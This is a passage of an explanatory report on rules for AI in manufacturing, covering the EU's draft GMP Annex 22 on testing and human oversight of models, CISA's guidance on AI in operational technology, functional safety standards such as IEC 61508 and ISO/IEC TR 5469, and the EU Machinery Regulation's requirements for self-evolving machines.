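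The drug maker must document and approve both before acceptance testing begins, so nobody can lower the pass mark after seeing the results. The data scientists who build the model don't decide alone what counts as good enough. Clause 2.2 requires the drug maker to have the documentation and review it, even if another company trained and tested the model.

If a firm sets aside test data from a shared pool, the people who develop the model must never have had access to that data. If the firm is too small to assign separate staff to training and testing, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The Stuttgart researchers' second round of tests, which reused the training cases, would not have met this standard.

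Clause 8 requires the firm to record which features led to the model's decisions during testing, for example with heat maps, and to review them before approving the results. Suppose all the pictures of chipped tablets came from a camera with a dark background. A model could score perfectly by rejecting dark pictures, and a heat map would reveal this by highlighting the background instead of the chip. Workers at the Siemens plant in Zug used heat maps to judge individual boards, whereas reviewers under Clause 8 use them to judge the model before it goes into production.

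The firm remains responsible for the model after launch. It must monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still resemble those it was tested on. If there is a change in the model, the process or the objects the model examines, such as a new tablet colour, the firm must consider a new test and justify any decision not to run one.

### A vision system that must match the inspectors

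Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Suppose a drug maker wants a vision system to replace the inspectors who accept or reject its tablets, and a batch of 20,000 tablets contains 200 defective ones. Of these, 190 are chipped and 10 carry the wrong strength mark, which could lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

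| Defect | Inspectors catch | Model catches | Escapes with inspectors | Escapes with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped (190) | 85% | 95% | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong strength mark (10) | 95% | 70% | 0.5 | 3 |
| All defects (200) | 85.5% | 93.75% | 29 | 12.5 |

The model catches more defects overall, so it would pass if the expert set a single criterion for all defects. But it would let through six times as many tablets with the wrong strength mark. To address this, the draft lets firms divide the inputs into subgroups, such as types and severities of defect, and set different criteria for each. The model fails if the expert requires it to catch at least 95 percent of wrong strength marks. The expert also needs to set a limit on false rejects.

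To apply the rule, a firm must know how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The tablet maker could measure it by giving its inspectors a batch with known defects. However, clause 4.3 requires only that the model do no worse than the inspectors, so if they catch only 60 percent of the defects, a model that also catches 60 percent would satisfy it.

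The firm must also test enough tablets in each subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence", which the draft leaves it to define. To be 95 percent confident that the model catches at least 95 percent of wrong strength marks, the firm could test it on 59 such tablets and require it to catch them all:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A model with a true catch rate of 95 percent would then have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. At ten wrongly marked tablets per batch, the firm would need all of them from about six batches, and it generally couldn't use any of them for training. It could make some on purpose, but the draft advises against using generative AI to create test data. That advice doesn't cover training data, so it would not rule out synthetic training pictures like those at Erlangen.

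### Trading model tests for human checks

A firm can avoid some of this testing if the model only advises a person. Clause 3.3 applies where a model gives input to an operator's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The description of intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the firm must monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process".

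Clause 10.5 adds that the firm must keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm tested the model, it may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

The description might state that the model marks suspect tablets, while an inspector looks at every tablet and makes the final decision. The firm would train the inspectors for this task, test them regularly and record their decisions. The process expert would still be responsible for the description, but the inspector would have a documented responsibility for defects that the model misses.

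Drapeau calls this an inverse relationship, since less assurance about the model requires more assurance about the person. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Sachin Bhandari of TrustBridge Compliance, a consultant to drug makers, calls it a trade. Bhandari considers the human side harder because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

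The tablet example shows what the trade involves. If the inspector looks at every tablet and either the inspector or the model can reject it, then:

share of defects that escape = (1 − s) × (1 − h)

Here s is the share of defects the model catches, and h is the share of the model's misses that the inspector catches. Suppose the firm wants no more than 5 percent of wrong strength marks to escape. A model that has caught 59 out of 59 meets this target without an inspector. Now suppose the firm tests it on only 14 such tablets and it catches them all. The firm can then be 95 percent confident only that s is at least about 0.8. To keep escapes at 5 percent, the inspector must make up the difference:

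0.2 × (1 − h) ≤ 0.05, so h ≥ 0.75

The firm could show this with the same confidence by planting 11 tablets that the screen wrongly marks as good and having the inspector catch all of them. It would spend less before launch, because it would need 25 test tablets instead of 59, but it would have to keep paying for tests as long as the system runs, because each result covers one inspector at one time. If the firm has five inspectors and retests each of them every three months, it needs 220 planted tablets a year.

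An h of 0.75 may also be too much to expect. In the chocolate experiment, participants missed about half of the faults the AI had missed. If inspectors did the same, up to 10 percent of wrong strength marks could go undetected, twice the firm's target.

Looking at every tablet is also slow, taking more than five and a half hours per batch at one second per tablet. But if the inspector checks only the tablets the model rejects, h is zero because the missed defects never reach a person, as in the example with 10,000 boards. Checking rejected tablets can make up for limited testing of false rejects, but not of escapes. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 don't draw this distinction, so the process expert would have to.

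The trade is more practical for decisions that come up a few times a week, though a person who reviews every output can still miss a pattern. Bhandari advised a client whose AI tool rated deviations (departures from approved procedures) by risk. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But a periodic review found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave lower ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

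The records required by clause 10.5 could help expose such a mistake if someone analyses them together. The separate requirement to monitor whether a model's inputs are still within its intended use could also help. A second signature on each classification probably wouldn't have helped, because the individual classifications looked plausible.

The draft doesn't set a minimum for the reduced testing, or specify whether the "no decrease" rule applies to the model alone or to the model and inspector together. Read literally, clause 3.3 requires a firm to monitor operators only if it has reduced testing. Yet an operator's performance matters even when the model has been fully tested, since the Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the program itself.

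The draft also doesn't limit how many outputs one person may review or for how long. If monitoring shows that an inspector gets tired, the firm might retrain the inspector instead of shortening the shift or testing the model properly. An inspector who is responsible in writing for what the model misses should at least know its miss rate.

### Objections to excluding a technology

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). One of the main objections was that the guidance should not categorically prohibit technologies such as language models, according to *European GMP Regulations*, Paris's (2026) account of a talk by Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is, what the model is for, and what controls and oversight are in place.

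ISPE, an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, argues in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* that the draft appears to introduce a "binary classification" and may not reflect a true risk-based framework. The society refers to ICH Q9, the international guideline on managing quality risks. Before the draft came out, the European drug industry federation had proposed an alternative in a position paper (EFPIA, 2024). It recommended considering the context of use, how much control the AI has, and how far a person takes part in the decision.

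The draft considers risk to some extent, since it excludes language models only from critical uses. Within those uses, though, it can produce odd results. A firm may use a lightly tested image model to advise on a critical decision if a person reviews its outputs, but may not use a thoroughly tested language model under the same review. Determinism also doesn't guarantee quality, because a frozen model that can't recognise a certain misprint will pass it every time.

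On the other hand, a firm that wants to use a language model has a reason to rate the use as low-risk, much as a production manager might put too many actions in Panigrahi's Proceed zone. An inspector can easily check whether a system contains a language model, but deciding whether a firm has judged its risks correctly takes longer and leaves more room for argument.

Many comments also asked for a section on training data and bias, according to O'Connell (2026), who interviewed Cuddy for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, although PIC/S listed the quality of training data among the draft's main concerns when it announced the consultation. Such a section could have helped Bhandari's client, whose model had been trained on data from the wrong kind of site.

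### Why regulators are cautious

The draft doesn't explain why models that can give different answers to the same input are unsuitable, but they are harder to test. If a deterministic model rejects a picture of a misprinted tablet once, it will reject that picture every time. A model that rejects it in 98 percent of attempts has an 82 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), but would still accept the tablet once in every 50 attempts on average. A firm would have to test each picture many times to detect such errors reliably.

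Repeatability is less useful in production than this suggests, because no two tablets produce exactly the same picture. Even a deterministic model may reject one chipped tablet and accept another that looks almost identical. But if a bad tablet reaches a customer, investigators can reproduce a deterministic model's mistake by running the stored picture through it again.

Drapeau argues that variable answers are not the main obstacle, since drug makers already validate biological tests whose results vary and manage people, who vary even more. Language models add other difficulties. A firm that didn't assemble the training data can't prove that its test cases weren't in it. When asked to explain an answer, the model produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached that answer. It can also give a high probability to words that are false, so its confidence is a poor basis for deciding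 when to involve a person. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without the drug maker noticing.

A firm could solve the last problem by running a frozen open model on its own computers, but it usually still could not inspect the model's training data.

Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together, as drug makers do with sterile production. In an aseptic process simulation, staff carry out the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the plant and its operators pass or fail together. A reviewer would similarly qualify for one task with one version of one system, for example by spotting invented references and unsupported claims about causes under realistic time pressure. This test could supply the value of h that clause 3.3 makes necessary. It would need repeating after every significant update, which could become expensive if the supplier updates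 its model often.

### The workshop and the final text

The regulators are now considering whether to relax the exclusion. In O'Connell's interview, Cuddy said the drafting group's main task was to decide whether the text can move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. The guidance would instead focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a firm can reduce the risks.

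EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions EMA put to experts. Many concern guardrails, which are controls that check, limit or block what a model does. EMA wanted evidence on whether guardrails can reliably prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations, what should happen when guardrails fail, and how much human oversight a firm would still need. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

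The workshop's first day was webcast to the public. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from three associations: EFPIA, ISPE and the Parenteral Drug Association. Industry groups had told EMA in February that they wanted the option of using language models in critical applications, so the presentations were unlikely to argue for continuing to exclude them. But EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

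In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on June 16, gives early 2027, which appears to be the latest official date. That date fits EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), which calls for the inspectors to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On November 4, Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft.

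Annex 22 may be delayed further because the inspectors plan to finish it alongside the revised Annex 11, which drew about 2,900 comments. Until the new texts take effect, inspectors who find AI in a drug plant have to apply the existing guide, including the current Annex 11.

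## Guidance and standards that keep AI out of safety functions

Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical decisions about medicines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025, gives similar advice about decisions that could injure people. It comes from cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and addressed to firms that run critical infrastructure such as water and power, but factories use the same kinds of controllers.

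The guidance has four principles. Firms should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI, set rules and tests for the AI they use, and build in human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail.

To illustrate the second principle, the agencies describe a fictional firm that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 percent. The only risk the firm lists is that it might replace equipment too early. A real firm should also consider that the AI might miss a failure, which could be much worse.

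### Which layer of the plant the AI works in

The agencies sort AI uses with the Purdue model, a common way to divide a plant's computers into layers.

| Level | Equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control systems for one line or process | Models that warn operators of equipment trouble |
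| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production databases | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows |

According to CISA, firms typically use predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid other uses, and some newer systems already go further. Yokogawa's FKDPP sets valves through the plant's control system, whereas CISA's Level 2 example only warns operators. NVIDIA's factory manager agent uses a language model to direct robots, which is work for the lower levels.

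The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back to the plant. Such an agent could recommend a new oven temperature, but a person or another system would have to set it.

The agencies are firmer about safety. They warn that AI can produce plausible but false information, and conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An agent could therefore report that the sensor on a robot's guard door seems faulty, but it shouldn't decide to bypass the sensor.

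### Oversight, skills and accountability

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes the control logic itself, the firm should have a person step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The team at Yokkaichi has such a fallback, though it removed human approval of individual valve settings after successful tests.

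The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode operators' manual skills. They recommend training operators to check the AI against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also list preserving skills as a benefit of keeping a human in the loop, but by Bainbridge's argument, a human who only approves proposals is unlikely to keep those skills.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they leave each firm to name those humans. A firm should define the duties of everyone who develops, runs or maintains the AI, including its suppliers, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. Its contracts should require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and should let the plant switch AI features off.

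CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from any user. This would also help with quality records, because if an agent works under an engineer's login, the record of a changed setting will name an engineer who may never have seen the change.

### What a safety function does

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of an international technical report, takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the basic standard in the field. A safety function puts or keeps equipment in a safe state to guard against a specific hazardous event.

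Suppose a robot moves heavy parts inside a fenced cell with an opening for deliveries. A laser scanner monitors the opening. When a person steps through, the scanner signals a safety controller, which cuts power to the robot's motors. The safety function includes the scanner, the controller and the power cutoff, so it fails if any of them fails.

Engineers first try to design the danger out, for example by using a weaker robot. They then add guards, protective devices and safety functions, and turn to warnings and instructions last.

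IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously or often, SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level divides the limit by ten. For a function that has to act less than about once a year, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at SIL 2. The required level depends on how badly the hazardous event could hurt someone and how likely it is.

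Under the draft scope of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, from the British standards body BSI, a person can be part of a safety system, but the standard doesn't cover human factors in detail. The experiments with inspectors suggest that a person may add little protection. Siemens workers with heat maps approved 3.1 percent of the AI's wrong advice, which as a failure rate would reach only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The people who answered low-confidence questions adopted 61 percent of the wrong suggestions, which would not reach any level. The comparison is rough because these tasks had nothing to do with safety.

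### Why the safety controller is separate

In the robot cell, one computer runs production and another runs the safety function. Suppose that once in ten years the production controller orders a dangerous movement while someone is in the cell, and that the safety function fails in 1 of 1,000 such cases. If the two fail independently, then:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

That is one accident every 10,000 years. If one computer did both jobs, a single crash could start the movement and disable the stop, and the rate could approach one accident every ten years.

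Separation also makes the production program easier to change. Engineers may edit it every week, and if it shared a computer with the safety function, they would have to show each time that the edit hadn't affected the safety function. With two controllers, they can leave the safety program alone and keep it short enough to check thoroughly. A factory can then connect an agent to the production controller without giving it access to the safety controller.

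The agent can still affect safety indirectly. If its plans send robots towards people often enough that the dangerous situation arises once a year instead of once in ten years, the same safety function will allow one accident in 1,000 years instead of one in 10,000. The factory therefore has to reassess the risk even though nobody has changed the safety controller.

### Three million hours without a failure

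Suppose a firm wants to replace the laser scanner with a camera and a learned model that recognises people. It might try to qualify the model by running it for a long time and counting the people it misses. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, the firm needs a test so long that a model with rate λ would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

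e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one failure per million hours (10⁻⁶), the test takes about 3 million hours. The table shows the time needed for the upper limit of each integrity level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
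| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

If the model fails once during the test, the test time needed for SIL 2 rises to about 4.7 million hours. Running a controller for 840 hours without failure, as long as FKDPP's first continuous run, would show only that it fails less than once every 280 hours. That may be good enough for controlling a valve when separate interlocks protect the plant.

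A supplier with 1,000 cameras in the field could collect 3 million hours in 125 days. But all the cameras would have to run the same version of the model, and a significant update would restart the count. The hours also have to include the difficult cases. If the model can't recognise a person kneeling behind a pallet, and nobody kneels behind a pallet during those 125 days, the test won't reveal that failure.

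Simulation is faster still. A hundred computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would need only 30 hours. However, someone must first think to include the pallet and the kneeling person in the simulated cell.

Engineers can't qualify a conventional safety controller by testing alone either. They use component data to calculate how often its hardware will fail, and often add a second channel in case the first one breaks. For the software, they write a precise specification, review the program against it and test it systematically. Operating history can also count as evidence. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is revising the annex on such "proven in use" arguments for the standard's third edition.

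Reviewers have much less to examine in a neural network. Its behaviour comes from training data instead of a specification, and its parameters can be too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) explains. This Indian edition has the same text as the international report. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested.

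### How the standards classify AI

ISO/IEC published the final version of TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, on January 8, 2024. As a technical report, it informs developers but sets no requirements. At the time of the 2023 draft, established functional safety standards didn't cover AI, and some explicitly forbade its use.

The report gives an example of a two-part classification. The first part is the AI's role, called its usage level. The factory examples in the table's last column are illustrative.

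| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A camera model stops a robot when a person approaches |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't decide automatically | A model diagnoses a failing safety sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A language model drafts the safety program |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent's plans trigger safety stops more often |
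| D | Kept apart so that it can't affect the safety function | An agent can only read inspection data |

The second part is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties needed for safety. They can develop and review Class I AI with existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, according to the report, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

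Under this scheme, a firm could use Class III technology only at Level D. The Bureau of Indian Standards says deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. The report doesn't classify language-model agents, but they seem likely to fall in Class III because nobody can fully specify or verify what they will do. An agent that directs transport robots would then be a problem even with a separate safety controller, because its routes affect how often robots meet people. To bring the agent down to Level D, the factory would have to keep people and robots apart or otherwise ensure that no route can raise the risk.

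The report also discusses adding a "supervisor" that validates or approves the AI's decisions. This can be a technical control or a person, perhaps with a simulation that shows what each decision would lead to. The report warns that a person doesn't always reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, a driver takes over from an autonomous car because it is going unusually slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. An operator who overrides a robot's cautious speed without seeing the oil on the floor would make the same mistake.

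The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn the report's ideas into binding requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The second matters most for factory agents. The series was unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period closed on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples.

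The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this series. In BSI's draft scope, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II if the developer also meets the requirements of TS 22440. For Class III, the scope mentions only the hardware that runs the software. BSI's summary of the draft of Part 3, on software, lists all three classes, so it isn't clear from the drafts how the standard will treat Class III.

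Voting on Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). If TS 22440 comes out after the new edition, the edition will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements that aren't yet available in final form.

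### What ISO 10218 asks of robots

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. The third edition of its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build robots into working cells. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* notes that the previous edition left many functional-safety requirements implied.

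Part 1 has clauses on emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, and limits on how far and how long a robot moves after a stop command. A mandatory annex covers the safety functions. The standard also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements (unrelated to the AI classes) and includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. New cybersecurity requirements apply where an attack could affect safety.

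None of the main clauses is specifically about AI. The safety functions have to work whatever program plans the robot's movements, so the requirement also works well for an agent. If the agent orders a movement that is too fast, the speed monitoring should stop the robot. But the factory must make sure the agent can't change the speed limit, just as it shouldn't be able to change its own process window.

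ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, not the robot alone, can be shown to be safe for work beside people. A slow, weak arm may be harmless when it holds a plastic cover but dangerous when it holds a sheet of sharp metal. An agent that reassigns the arm from covers to metal sheets therefore changes the application, even if the movements stay the same. Someone should assess the risk of each job before the agent is allowed to choose it.

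Firms that use robots have duties, as do manufacturers and integrators. A US standard published in September 2026 sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do to run them safely from day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). In Europe, machinery law also places duties on manufacturers.

Researchers are already designing safety systems around AI-controlled robots. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. Part of the motive is quality. Most robots follow fixed programs and can't adjust to variations in the material, which leads to costly differences between products. A reliable safety system would let the AI try to correct these differences without endangering anyone.

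### China's discussion of reliable agents

Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called the same conflict between AI and predictable control one of three bottlenecks for industrial agents in a speech reported by 程 (2026), in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段*. The others are a lack of computing power in PLCs and industrial computers, and a lack of standards that would let agents from different suppliers work together. Wu wants factories to isolate their control systems securely and introduce teams of agents step by step.

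Ma Pu of Kyland, a Chinese supplier of industrial networks and operating systems, wants safety and security built into the whole system rather than added externally (quoted in 张, 2026, *从“连得上”到“会思考”2026中国5G+工业互联网大会观察*). He also wants the system to block dangerous actions automatically and keep one fault from spreading along the line. Built-in protection is useful, but it doesn't replace a separate safety controller, because a fault in the shared system could disable the protection too. Kyland has a commercial interest in selling the whole system.

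Neither Wu nor Ma describes a test that an agent must pass before controlling a machine. The programme of a conference in Beijing from December 1 to 3, 2026, included reliability testing of industrial agents, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

### Safe machines that make bad parts

A separate safety system can prevent an agent from injuring anyone and still let it make bad parts for hours. Suppose an agent raises the temperature of a soldering oven enough to weaken the joints, but not enough to trip the oven's safety cut-off. Nobody is in danger, and every safety function is working correctly. If the inspection camera can't detect the weakness, a line that makes a board every 30 seconds will produce 480 bad ones in four hours.

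The same can happen with an agent that only gives advice. 张 describes an agent at the Chinese yarn dyer Fuchun that compares more than 30 inputs with past results and recommends machine settings. Even someone who knows nothing about dyeing can ask it for a result. Bad settings would spoil a batch of yarn without creating any danger that a safety function could detect.

For most factories, no standard seems to specify how reliably a factory's controls must stop an AI agent from making bad parts. IEC 61508 comes closest. It is mainly about protecting people and the environment, but under BSI's draft scope, firms could also apply it to systems that protect equipment or product where a failure would have serious economic consequences, though nothing obliges them to. ISO/IEC likewise includes damage to products in functional safety only "in some cases". ISO 9001 doesn't set a maximum failure rate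 for a firm's controls. Annex 22 would require tested performance for AI that affects quality, but only in medicine manufacturing.

A factory could use the same method to build a "quality function." For the oven, a separate PLC would compare the temperature with the approved process window and stop new boards from entering if the temperature is outside it. The agent would have no access to this PLC or its limits. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on how independent the people who check a safety system must be. A factory could apply the same idea by having someone other than the agent's developer test the limits.

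The quality function could be far less reliable than one that protects people. Suppose the agent sets a bad temperature ten times a year, and each time the line would lose 480 boards worth $20 each, or $9,600. Without the quality function, the factory would lose $96,000 a year. If the function fails one time in 100, the expected loss falls to $960 a year.

Testing can demonstrate this level of reliability. As with the wrongly marked tablets, an unbroken run of passes is enough. Passing 299 tests in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the function fails less than one time in 100 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). At one simulated temperature fault per minute, the tests take about five hours, compared with 340 years for a SIL 2 safety function on one machine. The tests should include the real temperature sensor, because the function will let bad boards through if it receives a wrong reading.

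Such a function detects only the faults its designers anticipated. It won't detect a worn stencil, or a temperature and conveyor speed that are each within the allowed range but together make a weak joint, so the factory still needs inspection. The quality function might stop new boards from entering the oven but keep the conveyor running until the oven is empty, to avoid ruining the boards already inside. If someone reaches into the machine during that time, the safety function must stop the conveyor, even though the factory loses those boards.

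## European law on machines with AI and on defective products

Machine makers in the EU must make their machines safe, whereas a factory can choose whether to build a quality function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Two other recent laws matter to factories that use agents. One changes how the EU regulates AI in machines, and the other determines who must pay when a defective product injures someone.

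Suppose a firm packs sliced ham in plastic trays, and a heated plate seals a film onto each tray. An AI agent notices wrinkles in the film and proposes lowering the plate's temperature from 150°C to 140°C. The engineer on shift approves, and the wrinkles disappear. But the lower temperature also weakens the seals, which the inspection camera can't detect. At 40 packs a minute, the line makes 19,200 packs in the next eight hours, and 2 percent of them, or 384, leak. Most buyers of the leaking packs find the ham dry and throw it away, but a few eat ham in which bacteria have grown and fall ill.

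### Control systems that learn or act with autonomy

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must assess a machine's risks, document its design, declare that it meets the safety requirements in Annex III and attach the CE mark. If the manufacturer follows the European standards recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements those standards cover.

Section 1.2.1 of the annex covers control systems. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and the control system must block any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether an operator makes the change or the machine does as it learns. For example, if the sealing machine stops when someone opens a guard, the agent must not be able to switch off that stop. An engineer's approval wouldn't make the change lawful, because the rule applies to people too.

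The European Union adds three requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy:

- The machine must not perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions and retain it for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

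The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A controller that keeps learning in use clearly qualifies. An agent built on a frozen language model might also qualify if it stores notes on past repairs and acts on them later. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

The one-year record covers safety decisions, so it wouldn't include the new sealing temperature. Section 1.1.9 separately requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, but it isn't clear whether an ordinary temperature setting counts as configuration.

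Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of work Bainbridge warned about. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also communicate "what it is going to do and why" in a way operators can understand. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a good approval request. But the explanation can be clear and still wrong, as with many of the commands in the Stuttgart experiment.

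### Which safety components need an outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for the products listed in Part A of Annex I they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Point 5 of the list covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, although only the safety system needs the outside assessment. Under Article 25(2), the notified body may examine the design, verify the individual machine or assess the manufacturer's quality system.

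The European Union justifies this in the regulation's preamble on the grounds that the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data could make harm more likely and more severe. The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions.

A camera model that learned to recognise people before it left the supplier, and no longer changes, falls between the two descriptions. Even if Part A doesn't cover it, Part B covers devices that detect people. A manufacturer may assess such a device without a notified body only if the device follows European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports in its explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no such standards on AI existed under the Machinery Regulation as of August 2026. Until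 they do, the manufacturer would probably need a notified body under either part.

The ham firm's agent does not need outside assessment if a separate safety controller handles the guards and emergency stops. Functional safety standards favour this separation for technical reasons. Under the regulation it also saves money, because a factory can update its agent without paying a notified body to assess the new version.

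### Supervising mobile machines from a distance

Annex III has separate rules for mobile machines that work without constant human control, such as transport robots. Section 3.1.1 defines a supervisor as a person responsible for supervising these machines, and the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device. Where this function is relevant, section 3.2.4 limits it to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do so only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

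The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, with alerts for dangerous or unforeseen situations. If the supervisory function isn't active, "the machinery shall not be able to operate". The robot must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when following a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk, it must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or both.

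This is a form of human on the loop, with legal limits on what the human can do. An agent may plan the routes, as NVIDIA's fleet management agent does, but the supervisor has to be a person. A factory with autonomous transport robots could therefore have nobody on the floor at night, but it would generally need someone responsible for supervising them remotely. The European Union doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. The alerts concern safe movement, so the supervisor would learn that a robot carrying ham had met a blocked aisle, but not that its trays leaked.

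### When a factory takes on the maker's duties

A factory that changes a machine can become its manufacturer in law. Article 18 applies to anyone who makes a "substantial modification", which Article 3(16) defines by several conditions. The change must come after the machine is on the market or in use, and can be physical or digital. The original manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Finally, it must make one of two measures necessary:

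- new guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system
- further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough

Lowering the sealing temperature within the range the builder planned for is not a substantial modification. If anything, it makes burns less likely. But letting the agent clear jams by moving the hot plate while the guard is open is a substantial modification if the builder never planned for it and the firm needs a new laser scanner connected to the safety controller to make it safe.

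It then has the manufacturer's duties under Article 10. It must assess the risks, prepare the documentation and keep it for at least ten years, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. If the change affects only one machine in a line, these duties apply only to that machine.

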